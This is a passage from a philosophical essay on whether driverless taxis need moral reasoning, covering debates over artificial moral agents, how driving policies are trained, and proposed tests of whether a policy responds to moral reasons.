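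Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first object that this argument would require far too many machines to have moral reasoning. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz holds that almost any everyday situation can become morally charged, because what a robot does or fails to do could harm someone. By that standard, factory robot arms would need moral reasoning, and so would a kettle with an internet connection if harm includes leaking personal data. Formosa and Ryan agree that this would be absurd, but reply that some machines that can harm people should be artificial moral agents, even though a toaster shouldn't.

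The second objection is that something can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A care home may bring in a therapy dog to keep its residents company. A dog that jumped up at a frail resident could break her hip, so trainers make sure that the dog is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, is their example of a machine in the dog's position. It looks for patterns in a caller's breathing and speech that are associated with a heart attack and gives the operator a risk level. Lives depend on these calls, but the operator makes the decisions and is responsible for them.

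Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can therefore pose a dilemma to anyone who says that artificial moral agents are inevitable. If this means that machines in such places will inevitably take on moral roles, Corti is a counterexample, because it is useful without having one. The weaker claim that machines will be in such places is true but uninteresting, since hospitals already have microwaves and coffee machines.

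This works as an answer to the inevitability claim. Alan Winfield, one of Poulsen's co-authors, agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and wrote in 2019 that the only ones were a few laboratory prototypes. Erica Neely, another co-author, disagrees because she thinks people will keep pushing towards more general machines out of curiosity. She may be right about what people will do, but that wouldn't make it a good idea. Formosa and Ryan themselves concede that being inevitable doesn't count in something's favour.

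Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, add that even if artificial moral agents already existed, we wouldn't have to use them. Similarly, governments have no duty to lay landmines just because landmines exist.

### Whether a driverless taxi has a moral role

Corti is a less helpful example for cars. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, points out that Corti isn't autonomous, because a person still has to take the call and send the ambulance. If the emergency service replaced its operators with software, the software would take over everything they did, including the parts that needed moral judgement. Fossa concludes that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, fully automating the task gives the machine a moral role.

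He thinks driving is such a task, so society must either forbid driverless cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build them with some. He prefers the last option.

The comparison with the dog has the same weakness. A therapy dog normally comes with a handler, who can lead it away if a resident gets frightened. A car at SAE Level 2 has something like a handler, because the person in the driving seat is supposed to be watching. A driverless taxi has no equivalent, since someone in a remote office may be able to tell it that an object in the road is only a bag but can't step in during the half second before a crash.

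But Fossa is too quick to conclude that the machine itself must do something like moral reasoning. A bank clerk needs to be honest because she could pocket some of your money, but the cash machine that replaced her only needs a reliable way of counting notes. Its designers dealt with the moral side of the job in advance. Alejandro Rosas, who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, uses cash machines to make this point and extends it to cars. He thinks programmers should make cars follow the law in crash dilemmas rather than do their own moral reasoning. So not everyone who defends research on artificial moral agents thinks a car should be one.

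Much of driving is like counting notes, in that a human in a hurry needs some self-control to stop at a red light and a car needs none. Other parts are more like answering emergency calls, such as working out that a woman waving in the road needs help. A company that removes the driver has to say who will do those parts of the job. It might say that its engineers have already done them, but it can't compare the car to Corti, which assists a human dispatcher who is still there to handle the call.

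Sison and Redín would reply that we never had to remove the driver. Laws could require a human to stay in control, and in 2021 they thought the commercial pressure to remove the driver was fading, since Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in self-driving cars. That prediction looks poor now that Waymo carries paying passengers in more than a dozen cities. But their main point still holds, because California could have refused Waymo the permit it needed to charge the public for driverless rides there.

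### Safe machines and moral machines

Scheutz has argued that the only way to minimise the harm robots do is to make them morally competent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we haven't dealt with any other dangerous machine this way. Lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards over their blades. Where safety features aren't enough, we limit where people can use the machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They say that if the aim is to stop robots hurting people, we should make safe robots and call them "safe". Calling them "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them, which may be good for sales but is a kind of deception.

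Much of this is right about cars. The child who runs into the road needs a car that detects her sooner, brakes harder and was already going slowly past the parked vans, and better ethics would not make up for worse brakes.

Formosa and Ryan think the choice between safe machines and moral ones is a false one. They describe three kinds of case in which they think safety isn't enough, provided that passing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate:

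- Doing nothing would let someone come to harm. A safe robot won't knock you into a river, but it won't pull you out either.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a car can't avoid hitting someone.
- Safety conflicts with something else that matters. A robot that cared only about safety would make a patient take her medicine even if she had decided not to.

All three can come up in a driverless taxi. The taxi might drive past someone who has collapsed, or have to choose whom to hit. A passenger might also ask to get out on a dark road with no pavement because the man sharing the taxi has started threatening her. Stopping only in approved places is a sensible safety rule, but following it in this case would be terrible.

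Fossa gives a similar example, in which a patient of sound mind decides to stop eating and her care robot goes on feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, but its action still seems wrong. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of Poulsen's co-authors, point out that a good action can involve some harm. A robot looking after a small boy might be right to push him over if that was the only way to stop him running in front of a car.

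Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept these examples, because they say that ethics is about more than safety. But Fossa notices that this makes it odd for them to recommend "safe robots" as the name for what we should build. An engineer who knows only that the taxi should be safe doesn't know whether it should let the frightened passenger out.

It doesn't follow that the taxi has to make a moral judgement. The company could anticipate such passengers and write a rule that lets anyone who asks get out as soon as the car can stop. Adam Poulsen describes a wheelchair that works this way. It can drive itself, but for the sake of an impatient user's independence, it lets her take over the steering and speed. If she is about to hit something, it locks her out of the controls. Poulsen presents letting her take over as an ethical decision by the wheelchair, but the wheelchair could equally be following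 two values and a fixed order of priority, all of which the designers chose.

The examples show that somebody has to make moral judgements that go beyond safety, but somebody at the company could make them. To show that the car has to make them, Formosa and Ryan need cases that nobody could settle in advance and that leave no time to ask a human. Their main example, emergency braking, leaves no time to ask, but engineers know that emergencies will happen and can decide years ahead what the car should do. The frightened passenger may be harder to foresee, but the taxi could put her through to a person.

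A case might meet both conditions if a crowd were running from an explosion and a self-driving taxi were blocking the way out of a narrow street. The taxi could clear the way by driving over a kerb and across someone's lawn, which it would never normally do. A decent human driver would do this at once, but a taxi with only its usual rules might not move. Such cases must be rare, but they are the best argument for putting some moral judgement into the car itself.

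### Complexity, AlphaGo and public streets

Such cases are also what the argument from complexity is about. It has three steps:

1. Robots are becoming so complex that their engineers can't predict what they will do in new situations.
2. So the engineers can't foresee every situation in which a robot might do something morally bad, and programme the right response.
3. So the robot needs moral competence to govern its own behaviour.

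Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people choose whether to build unpredictable machines and where to put them. Their example is AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go. Its designers often had no idea what move it would make next, but this wasn't a moral problem, because all it could do was play Go. They say a machine's complexity doesn't matter if we restrict the context in which it operates.

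Restricting the context works much less well on a public street. AlphaGo is harmless because a bad move can only lose a game. A driverless taxi also has a restricted context, its operational design domain, which may limit it to one city and certain speeds and keep it off the road in snow. But that domain still includes people, such as the child who runs after her ball. As Formosa and Ryan say, we could restrict a car as tightly as AlphaGo only by not using it.

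They also discuss a later proposal of Robbins's, which he calls envelopment. A humanoid robot that washed dishes at the sink might hit someone with a pan. A dishwasher avoids the problem by keeping the plates and water inside a box. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone without human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, where road signs would be readable by the cars in any weather.

Formosa and Ryan object that a car in such a zone can still break down in front of another one, and that people and animals will sometimes get in. They also think envelopment could lead to more deaths, because everyone outside the zones would still depend on human drivers, who are more dangerous. This second objection assumes that self-driving cars are safer than people in ordinary traffic, which Formosa and Ryan treat as a likely benefit but don't try to prove. If the cars aren't safer, confining them to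 the zones looks like a good idea.

Envelopment works in some places. Airport shuttles on closed tracks are already in something close to a box, and motorways keep out pedestrians and cyclists. It can also be partial. A taxi limited to 15 miles per hour will meet as many surprises as a faster one, but it will have more time to stop and do less damage if it doesn't. Restriction can't make an ordinary street like a Go board, though, unless we clear the public out of it.

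The argument from complexity also fails, because step 3 doesn't follow. If engineers can't predict what the software will do, giving it moral competence means adding more software, which they may not be able to predict either. The Andersons think their approach avoids this because a single ethical principle, learned from cases that ethicists agree on, would govern everything the machine did, even in situations nobody had anticipated. But a principle about protecting children doesn't help if a car misclassifies a child as a paper bag. Winfield rejects the argument altogether. He says that all robots behave somewhat unpredictably because the world is unpredictable, and that artificial moral agents would need tougher testing than other robots before use.

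Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider the objection that people are unpredictable too, and we still give them moral roles. They answer that society imprisons people who do serious wrong, and that most of us assume a stranger won't hurt us on purpose. Neely calls this a double standard, since we lock people up for wrong they have done rather than restricting everybody in case they do it.

She is right that the answer is unfair as it stands, but there are better reasons for treating cars differently. We have a lot of experience of how ordinary adults behave, and very little of how new software does. A bad driver also drives only one car at a time, whereas a fault in a company's software may be in thousands of taxis at once.

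### Public trust

Some machine ethicists hope that people will be less afraid of robots that have ethics built in. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, someone should explain how it works. If it is the designers, they should have a code of conduct. If it is the development process, there should be standards and certification. None of these requires the robot to reason about ethics.

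They also say it is inconsistent to argue that we should build artificial moral agents because robots are unpredictable, and then to say that these agents will earn our trust. This is less convincing, because a machine could be unpredictable in small things and still be dependable in important ones. You can trust a taxi driver not to drive on the pavement without knowing which route she will take.

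Even so, the argument from trust is weak, because the people most likely to defend it have mostly given it up. Formosa and Ryan point out that moral reasoning could make a machine harder to predict. A simple bomb explodes when you drop it, but a weapon with ethical constraints may not go off if it detects a child. They conclude that trust doesn't count for or against artificial moral agents in general. Winfield doubts that a robot's ethics would much affect whether people trusted it, and says that nobody will know without field trials.

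### Preventing misuse

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again. A robot with morals might have refused, and some people see this as a reason to build one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that such a robot would limit people's freedom, often in cases where it isn't clear what the right thing to do is. They imagine a couple who have been drinking at home. The man becomes violent, and the woman runs to her car to get away, but the car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting.

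The example is powerful, but it doesn't obviously support their side. The breathalyser strands her because it does no moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan ask why this would be better than a car that could at least take her situation into account. But the car couldn't verify her situation. It would have to rely on what she told it, and any drunk driver could learn to tell the same story. Poulsen, who wants more artificial moral agents in healthcare, says he would never make a breathalyser one of them.

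A driverless taxi would take her away even though she had been drinking, and it wouldn't have to judge anything. This fits a point that Formosa and Ryan quote from Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, that making a robot more capable can solve a problem that making it more ethical would not.

Their other example is an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Neely thinks whether the robot should bring it depends on the robot's purpose. If the person has agreed to have the robot look after her health, it should probably refuse. If the robot is only an extra pair of hands, it should fetch the wine, since nobody wants a tool for picking things up to dispute their choices. Neely calls preventing misuse a "pretty bad reason" for building artificial moral agents, because almost any object can be misused.

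Building ethics into a robot also creates a new way to misuse it. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. The robot's rules for helping people were all in one place, so a hacker would have known what to change.

### Better judgement than ours

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few people live as moral saints but a robot could. A robot wouldn't get tired or angry, and it wouldn't favour its friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have three objections.

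Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first argue that a machine can be better at morality only if there is a standard to judge it by, and that philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths and how we could know them. They give the example of a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. Not everyone would agree that this was right.

But we don't need a complete theory of morality to see that some decisions are better than others. Formosa and Ryan point out that every plausible theory condemns killing people for fun. Hardly anyone thinks it is fine to speed past a school because you are late. A machine that avoided clear wrongs more reliably than we do would be better in one important way, even if nobody knew what it should do in the cliff case.

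The Andersons take disagreement more seriously. They say machines shouldn't operate on their own in any area where there is no consensus about what they should do. They have in mind areas like care for the elderly, where they think experts agree on many cases. Applied strictly to driving, though, the rule would keep driverless cars off the road until people agreed about the cliff case.

The second objection is that emotions may be necessary for good moral judgement. Formosa and Ryan reply that emotions may help humans without being necessary for every possible reasoner. This raises the same issue as the earlier disagreement between Véliz and Semler.

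Formosa and Ryan also give a case in which they think a car would do better than a person. The car must either hit a tree and kill its occupant or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, while a car could have time to take the moral considerations into account. This is true, but engineers who set the policy beforehand have months to think about it, which is better than half a second, even for a fast computer. The example therefore supports deciding in advance more than having the car do the moral reasoning.

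The third objection is that we might get worse at moral reasoning if machines did it for us. Poulsen compares this to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has shown to be true. Neely says that owning a calculator doesn't stop her doing arithmetic herself. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, especially in care work, but think it is a reason to be careful about which tasks we hand over. Cars are probably one of the less worrying cases, because someone who stops driving gets less practice at being patient with cyclists but can still practise patience with neighbours and family.

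### A better understanding of morality

The last reason is that we might learn something about ethics by trying to put it into a machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason about right and wrong. That reasoning, they say, depends on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation, so a machine that ran on a theory wouldn't teach us much about human morality.

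This overlooks that we might also want to understand how we ought to reason. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons' program MedEthEx, which learned from experts' judgements about particular medical cases. The Andersons say it produced a principle that the experts had been following but that no one had ever stated. By contrast, Winfield says that experiments in which a simple robot faced an evenly balanced dilemma persuaded him that it is a fallacy to think robots could resolve dilemmas better than humans.

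These modest results are enough to show that research on such machines can be worth doing, but they aren't a reason to sell the machines or put them on the road. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could agree, because they want academics to keep studying the issues during the moratorium.

### The moratorium

The scope of the moratorium is not entirely clear. In their conclusion, van Wynsberghe and Robbins apply it to the commercialisation of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". A company could avoid a ban on such claims by changing how it advertises its robots. Their abstract is broader, saying that the development of commercially available artificial moral agents should stop until someone gives good reasons for it. Neither version would affect a self-driving taxi designed only to be safe and advertised only as safe.

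Winfield thought the proposal was premature in 2019, because nobody had started developing such machines commercially. A more basic problem is that bad arguments for making something don't justify banning it. Nobody has given a compelling reason for making garden gnomes, but it would be strange to outlaw them for that reason. A ban needs evidence that the product does harm and that milder measures wouldn't deal with that harm.

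Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention some harms. People might believe that a "moral" robot cares about them, but a rule against misleading advertising would address this more directly and would still let people buy the robot if they understood what it was. People might lose moral skills, but this seems a reason to keep the machines out of some jobs, not to ban them everywhere. The machines might also be unpredictable and dangerous. That is a good reason to make a car company prove that its cars are safe before it sells them, but it applies just as much to cars that do no moral reasoning.

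### Sison and Redín, and Bryson

Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that we don't need artificial moral agents, but they think the case needs a theory of what a moral agent is. They take theirs from Aristotle, who held that moral agents are beings that act voluntarily. A voluntary act starts in the agent, who wants something and knows what she is doing to get it.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can't meet either condition. People give it a goal, and it can only find the means. When a self-driving taxi picks a route to the airport, for example, the passenger is the one who wants to get there. They also argue that a machine doesn't understand what it is doing, since it only follows mechanical rules.

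Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also use Aristotle's distinction between production and action. We judge production by its results, so a good potter is someone who makes good pots. We judge action by what it shows about the agent as a whole, including why she did it. A politician who gives money to the poor to get his picture in the paper has done something useful but not generous. On this view, we can praise a self-driving car that gets everyone home unhurt only for producing a good result.

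Sison and Redín think that a being that couldn't behave badly probably wouldn't be acting voluntarily, because it wouldn't be free. The Andersons want machines that are unable to act unethically, and count this as an advantage. The two views are compatible, since the Andersons don't think their machines are full moral agents and want to blame the designers when something goes wrong. But the more the Andersons' project succeeded, the less its machines would be like moral agents in Aristotle's sense.

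An adult can think about the goals she grew up with and drop some of them. Personal autonomy involves doing this, and no taxi does it. That is the natural reply to a critic who says that people also get their goals from outside, from evolution and their parents. So the Aristotelian argument explains fairly well why present-day cars aren't moral agents. It doesn't settle whether to build a machine that sorts options into permissible and impermissible and acts on the result, because someone could accept everything Aristotle says about voluntary action and still find such a machine useful.

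Bryson's position in *Patiency is not a virtue* is almost the reverse. She thinks people could build AI systems that were moral agents or moral patients, but that neither would be desirable. She understands ethics as the set of behaviour that maintains a society, and she doubts that we could construct a coherent ethics that gave machines either status. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

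If a company could make a taxi that could be wronged, and could just as easily make one that couldn't, the second seems a much better product, because nobody would have to worry about wronging it by scrapping it. But the slogan is about moral patients, meaning machines that we would owe something to. If a machine could be a moral agent without being a patient, the slogan would give us no reason not to build it, and we would need a different objection to machines that can do wrong.

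Formosa and Ryan rely on this gap. They say that a simple car that weighed moral considerations in a crash would have no important moral status, so we could put it to work without wronging it. They accept that a fully conscious machine would be different, but deny that this is a reason not to make one, since we have babies even though we aren't allowed to treat them as slaves. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because most parents don't have children in order to put them to work, whereas a company that builds a taxi makes it only to carry passengers all day.

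### What is left of the seven reasons

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that artificial moral agents aren't inevitable, and that inevitability wouldn't be a reason to build them anyway. They also reject the argument that building them would increase public trust, because there are more direct ways to earn trust and nobody has shown that giving machines moral reasoning would help.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have shown that supporters of artificial moral agents took for granted that a machine could stop people doing wrong, or judge some things better than we do. This only shifts the burden of proof, because they haven't shown that a machine couldn't do either. The hope that building such machines would help us understand morality better survives their objection, but it supports work only in laboratories.

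The two remaining reasons, preventing harm and complexity, matter most for cars. Safety features do most of what people wanted moral reasoning for, but they don't determine what a car should do when safety isn't the only concern. Restricting the context works for AlphaGo, but not for a car on a street full of people. This leaves an argument for artificial moral agents that is much narrower than Scheutz's, about emergencies that nobody foresaw and that leave no time to ask for help.

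Someone who wants to give a taxi moral reasoning to handle those emergencies should have to show that it would handle them better than a taxi that simply brakes. None of the replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins contains evidence of that. Human drivers sometimes do the right thing in situations that no rule covers, so the company that removed the driver should also be able to say what its taxi will do in them.

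## Whether a machine that responds only as trained can act morally

Engineers make a learned driving policy for a driverless taxi by training a model to turn sensor data into a path, which the car follows. They don't write out what the car should do in each situation. Several philosophers have given reasons to think that a machine made this way can't act morally, however well it behaves.

### How engineers train a driving policy

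Engineers often start with imitation. They record people driving, cut the recordings into short clips, and pair the sensor data in each clip with the path that the driver took next. The model receives the sensor data and predicts a path. A training program measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it, and does this again many times over. The measure of error is the loss, and a simple version looks like this:

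*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*π*(*o*ᵢ; *θ*) − *a*ᵢ‖²

Here *N* is the number of clips, *o*ᵢ is the sensor data from clip *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the human driver's path, written as a list of positions. The model's internal numbers are *θ*, and *π*(*o*ᵢ; *θ*) is the path it predicts with them. The loss is the average squared distance between the model's path and the driver's.

Nothing in the formula refers to injury. If one driver swerved a metre to miss a child and another swerved a metre to miss a puddle, failing to copy either swerve adds the same amount to the loss. Rare events also have little effect on an average. Suppose 10 clips out of 100,000 show a child running out, and a policy that ignores children has an error of 500 in each. This adds only 0.05 to the loss, which the policy could offset by copying ordinary driving slightly more closely. Engineers can correct for this by collecting more clips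 of children or giving those clips extra weight, but someone has to decide to do it.

A model trained by imitation also has few examples of how to get out of trouble, because the recorded drivers mostly stayed out of it. Reinforcement learning can help. The model drives in a simulator, a program gives what happens a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the reward adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 10,000 for hitting a person. If going faster past a playground gains 5 points and adds a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting someone, the expected penalty is 2.5 points, so training will favour going faster. Raising the penalty to 100,000 makes the expected penalty 25 points, so training will favour slowing down. Whoever picks the penalty is making a moral judgement, even if it looks like a technical setting.

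Engineers can also write safety limits by hand. A separate, untrained program checks each path against these limits before the car follows it. It might reject any path that passes within a metre of a person at more than walking pace, and brake fully if none of the model's paths is acceptable. Unlike the model's internal numbers, these limits are rules that people can read and object to.

### The child and the ball, from camera to brakes

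Suppose the child is still on the pavement, bouncing her ball, as the car approaches. The cameras produce grids of colour values and the lidar produces distances. In some systems, one network puts a box round her and labels it "pedestrian" before another network plans the path. In others, a single network plans the path directly from the sensor data, and engineers may not be able to tell which of its internal numbers represent her.

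*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving models, would class her as "dormant" at this stage, because she isn't affecting how the car should move but could do something within half a second that would. It classes an object as "active" if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or direction, and as a "distractor" if it is visible but has no plausible way of affecting the car, like a vehicle parked well off to the side.

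The ball rolls out and she runs after it. The model's next path is a list of positions spaced closer together, which represents slowing down. The safety program checks the path and, if it still goes too close to her, substitutes full braking. A controller converts the result into brake pressure, and the car stops.

None of these steps has to involve a judgement that hurting her would be wrong. People supplied the moral considerations earlier. Some of the recorded drivers slowed down near children because they didn't want to hurt them. An engineer chose the penalty for hitting a person, and someone else decided how close the car could pass. The company decided that the result was safe enough for a street where children play.

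*Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence* argues that driving software can't categorise the road scene in terms of human values. If this is a claim about labels, it is too strong, since engineers can label children, and training might produce an internal state that distinguishes living things from paper bags. But that state could be useful because it helps the model predict what human drivers do, even if the model doesn't represent why they do it.

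### Values that come from outside

Formosa and colleagues liken the training of AI systems to oppressive socialisation, an upbringing that leads people to accept values that keep them down. On the theories of personal autonomy they draw on, a person's values must be authentically her own, and she must have certain skills and attitudes, such as critical reflection and some self-respect. Some philosophers think it is enough to want to have the desires one acts on. Others reply that a woman might be glad to be obedient only because an oppressive upbringing taught her to be. Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems resemble her, because people impose "values" on them through training, data and feedback, and the systems can't critically revise them.

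An obvious objection is that people also get values from outside, through their upbringing. If such values didn't count, nobody would be a moral agent. Johnson's argument faced the same objection.

This reply answers the claim that getting its values from outside is enough to disqualify a machine, but it doesn't address whether the machine can revise those values. Adults can give up values they grew up with, but a car whose learned driving policy stays fixed on the road can't revise that policy. Engineers can retrain it after a crash, but then they, not the car, have decided that something was wrong with how it drove.

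Even so, a car's lack of personal autonomy isn't enough by itself to show that it lacks moral agency and so can't do wrong. Someone whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband in everything may not fully govern her own life, but she still does wrong if she drives past an injured child because he is in a hurry. Formosa and colleagues also say that autonomy requires a good range of options, and use Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can only choose whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has little control over his life, but he could still wrong another man in the pit by taking the last of the water.

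The comparison with oppression also credits the car with too much. Oppressive socialisation suppresses what someone might otherwise have cared about. But before training, a driving model's internal numbers are typically random, and it cares about nothing that training could suppress.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that choose their own targets. They doubt that anyone could reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow, and argue that even a machine that always reached the right verdict would have a moral defect, because it couldn't act for the right reasons. People have a similar worry about a soldier who shoots because he loves killing. His motive is badly wrong even if the laws of war happen to permit every shot.

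The objection, applied to the car, is that a decent driver brakes for the child's sake, while the car brakes because its training made braking the likely output. Trained systems meet cases that no one foresaw, so they aren't just carrying out decisions that their engineers made in advance, though the objection can seem decisive if we picture them that way. For example, if the car stops for a child in a dragon costume riding a unicycle across the road, it isn't following a decision that anyone made about that situation.

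However, a machine can handle a new case without responding to what matters in it. One policy might stop for the dragon because its internal states track living things that a collision would injure, while another might stop because the scene resembles others in which recorded drivers braked. The two would behave differently where the recorded drivers behaved badly. If those drivers habitually squeezed past cyclists, the second policy would do so too, while the first would leave more room.

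In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) discusses a machine much like the imitator. His imaginary Moral Decision Machine has a database of human moral decisions and applies them, with some discernment, to new situations. He argues that its responses to moral reasons are functionally equivalent to people's. But it relies entirely on moral deference, meaning that it treats what other people do as settling what is right, whatever the evidence against it. He thinks this undermines its autonomy, so that it can't be responsible and isn't a moral agent. More tentatively, he extends the point to systems that learn under human supervision or from data about human behaviour.

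Gudmunsen compares the machine's reliance on people to a blind person's reliance on directions, which is sensible when the person has no better way of finding out. But a blind person asks for directions because they want to get somewhere, whereas the imitation-trained car has no goal of doing right that copying people would help it reach. This makes it doubtful that the car defers to people at all, and it strengthens the objection that the car isn't acting for moral reasons.

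Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. The car no longer has to copy drivers who squeeze past cyclists, but the engineers' scores are the final standard in its training, just as the drivers' paths are in imitation learning. To meet Semler's standard, the car would have to treat the cyclist's possible injury as a reason not to take the path. A trained policy might come to do this, but stopping for a dragon wouldn't show that it had.

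### Having the wrong history

In a 2016 paper and in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä object to counting robots as moral agents because of how machines acquire their characters. In the passages Gudmunsen quotes, they claim that a robot could have all the capacities a moral agent needs and still not be one, because other agents engineered those capacities into it. They think this is close to manipulation, which takes away a person's responsibility.

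Two stories from the philosophy of free will show why someone might believe this. In Alfred Mele's story, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do exactly what she wants many years later. In Derk Pereboom's, neuroscientists programme a man called Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, so he eventually decides to kill someone. Both men can think about what they are doing, but many people feel that they aren't responsible for it. If that is right, and a robot's relationship to its engineers is like Ernie's to Diana, the robot isn't responsible either.

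Philosophers who reject the conclusion often say that Ernie is not relevantly different from anyone else, since we are all products of genes and upbringing we didn't choose. Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters is the sort of person someone is now, not how he came to be that way. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that a person's choices can be her own even if earlier causes determined them, as long as they come from her own authentic goals and values. Gudmunsen points out that this misses the challenge, because someone who agrees with Frankfurt can accept their answer and say that Ernie's values are authentic too.

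Gudmunsen tries to supply the missing difference. He adapts the idea of a "causal source" from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define an action's causal source as whichever earlier factor has the strongest and most reliable causal connection with it. He proposes that you aren't autonomous in doing something, and can't be responsible for it, if its causal source is another agent's action. Diana's assembling the egg is the causal source of what Ernie does. What ordinary parents do isn't the causal source of what their child does thirty years later, because her own decisions, and evolved dispositions that nobody designed, have a stronger connection with it.

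He limits the condition to other agents because of cases like Hannah Tierney and David Glick's, in which a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes. Even if the pothole is the causal source of the crash, the driver is still to blame.

It follows that designed beings could be responsible, contrary to Hakli and Mäkelä, if their designers left enough to chance or to something like natural selection. But Gudmunsen thinks no existing designed system qualifies, and neither does anything engineers produce by the usual methods of machine learning, because they would have trained a system differently if they had wanted it to do something else.

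Gudmunsen accepts an awkward consequence of his condition. Mele imagines that a woman, Beth, passes through a strange electrical field that replaces her values with someone else's. On Gudmunsen's view, she can still be responsible for what she does afterwards if the field was natural, but not if somebody arranged it. Her values change in the same way in both cases, so it is hard to believe that she can be blamed in only one of them because of how the field arose, which she may never learn. His condition also implies that if lightning scrambled a robot's character but left it coherent, the robot would be closer to moral agency than one whose makers had carefully taught it to be kind.

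The argument from history may not be needed for present-day cars. Gudmunsen himself observes that they don't choose their destinations, their goals or the rules they follow, so they lack autonomy whether or not being designed takes it away. History would matter more for a future robot that could examine its values and give some of them up. But that ability seems a better guide to whether the robot can do wrong than the fact that somebody built it.

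### What credit a guide dog earns

Guide dogs also do their jobs because people trained them, partly by rewarding the right behaviour. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), John Sullins asks whether a good guide dog deserves moral praise or whether all of it belongs to the people who provide the dog. He thinks the dog deserves some and gives two possible reasons. The less controversial one is that something that does its job well shares in the moral value of what it helps people do. The other is that dogs have desires and a well-being of their own, and perhaps enough independence to bear a very small amount of responsibility.

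The less controversial reason to credit a self-driving car is that it is useful, for example when it gets a blind passenger safely to her doctor. A white cane deserves credit for the same reason, so a machine can earn this kind of credit without being able to do right or wrong.

The other ground fits the dog much better than the car. A guide dog that wants to chase a cat may keep walking instead. The dog is then holding back a desire, though it isn't obvious that this is a moral achievement. Nothing suggests that a car has competing desires that its training helps it resist.

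Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into traffic. This refusal looks even more like a moral act, since the dog disobeys its owner to keep her safe. On Gudmunsen's condition, though, the trainer may well be the causal source of the refusal, while the dog's evolved appetite is the source when it steals a sandwich. Stealing the sandwich would then be more truly the dog's own act than saving its owner's life. If that seems wrong, we have another reason to doubt the condition.

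It is more useful to ask what the dog is responding to when it refuses. It might stop because its owner would get hurt, or only because it habitually stops for cars. Either way, it can do people a great deal of good, like the therapy dog that comforts care-home residents. To find out why it stops, somebody would have to vary the situation.

### Changing one fact at a time

The same method could test whether a driving policy responds to moral reasons, which is one of Semler's four capacities. Testers would change one morally relevant fact in a scene, keep everything else the same, and see whether the driving changed.

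The simplest change would be to remove the child from the sensor data. Chembu and colleagues define an active object in nearly this way, by comparing the actual scene with one in which the object was absent for the previous two seconds. But a car that stopped for the child might also stop for a wheelie bin, so the result would show only that the car avoids large obstacles.

A more useful test would keep the danger of a collision constant. In one version of the scene with the woman waving in the road, her husband has collapsed on the pavement behind her. In another, he is standing there looking at his phone. The woman is in the same place in both, so a car that only avoids collisions would treat them the same. A car that responded to the man's need would act differently when he had collapsed, such as by stopping and putting its passenger through to someone who could help.

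A trained model may alter its path a little whenever the picture changes, so the test also needs a control. Testers could leave the man on the ground and change only the colour of his coat. If *D* is the average distance between two paths, they would calculate:

*R* = *D*(*a*, *a*ₘ) − *D*(*a*, *a*ₖ)

Here *a* is the car's path in the original scene, *a*ₘ is its path when the man is standing, and *a*ₖ is its path when his coat is a different colour. If *R* is close to zero, his collapse affects the driving no more than his coat does. A large *R* isn't enough to pass, because the car might have sped away. Somebody would have to judge whether the difference was an improvement, and also record responses that don't show up in the path, such as a call for help.

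The test also has to show that the car responds to the man's collapse and not to something that usually goes with it. The car might have learned to stop for crowds, which often gather round people who collapse. Testers could put the same crowd round a street musician, or leave the man lying there alone.

Engineers could get a machine to pass a single test by writing a rule about people lying on pavements. Gudmunsen says responsiveness varies in range and precision. Range is how many types of moral reason an agent responds to, and precision is how finely it responds to them, for instance to each person's interests separately instead of to a group's interests in general. He thinks a moral agent needs at least the range and precision of an average human. The rule wouldn't achieve much because it would add only one type of reason to the machine's range.

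Véliz wouldn't accept a car as a moral agent even if it passed every such test, because passing doesn't show that the man matters to the car. A car that failed most of the tests wouldn't meet Semler's standard either, so the results should interest both of them.

### Driving models that give reasons in words

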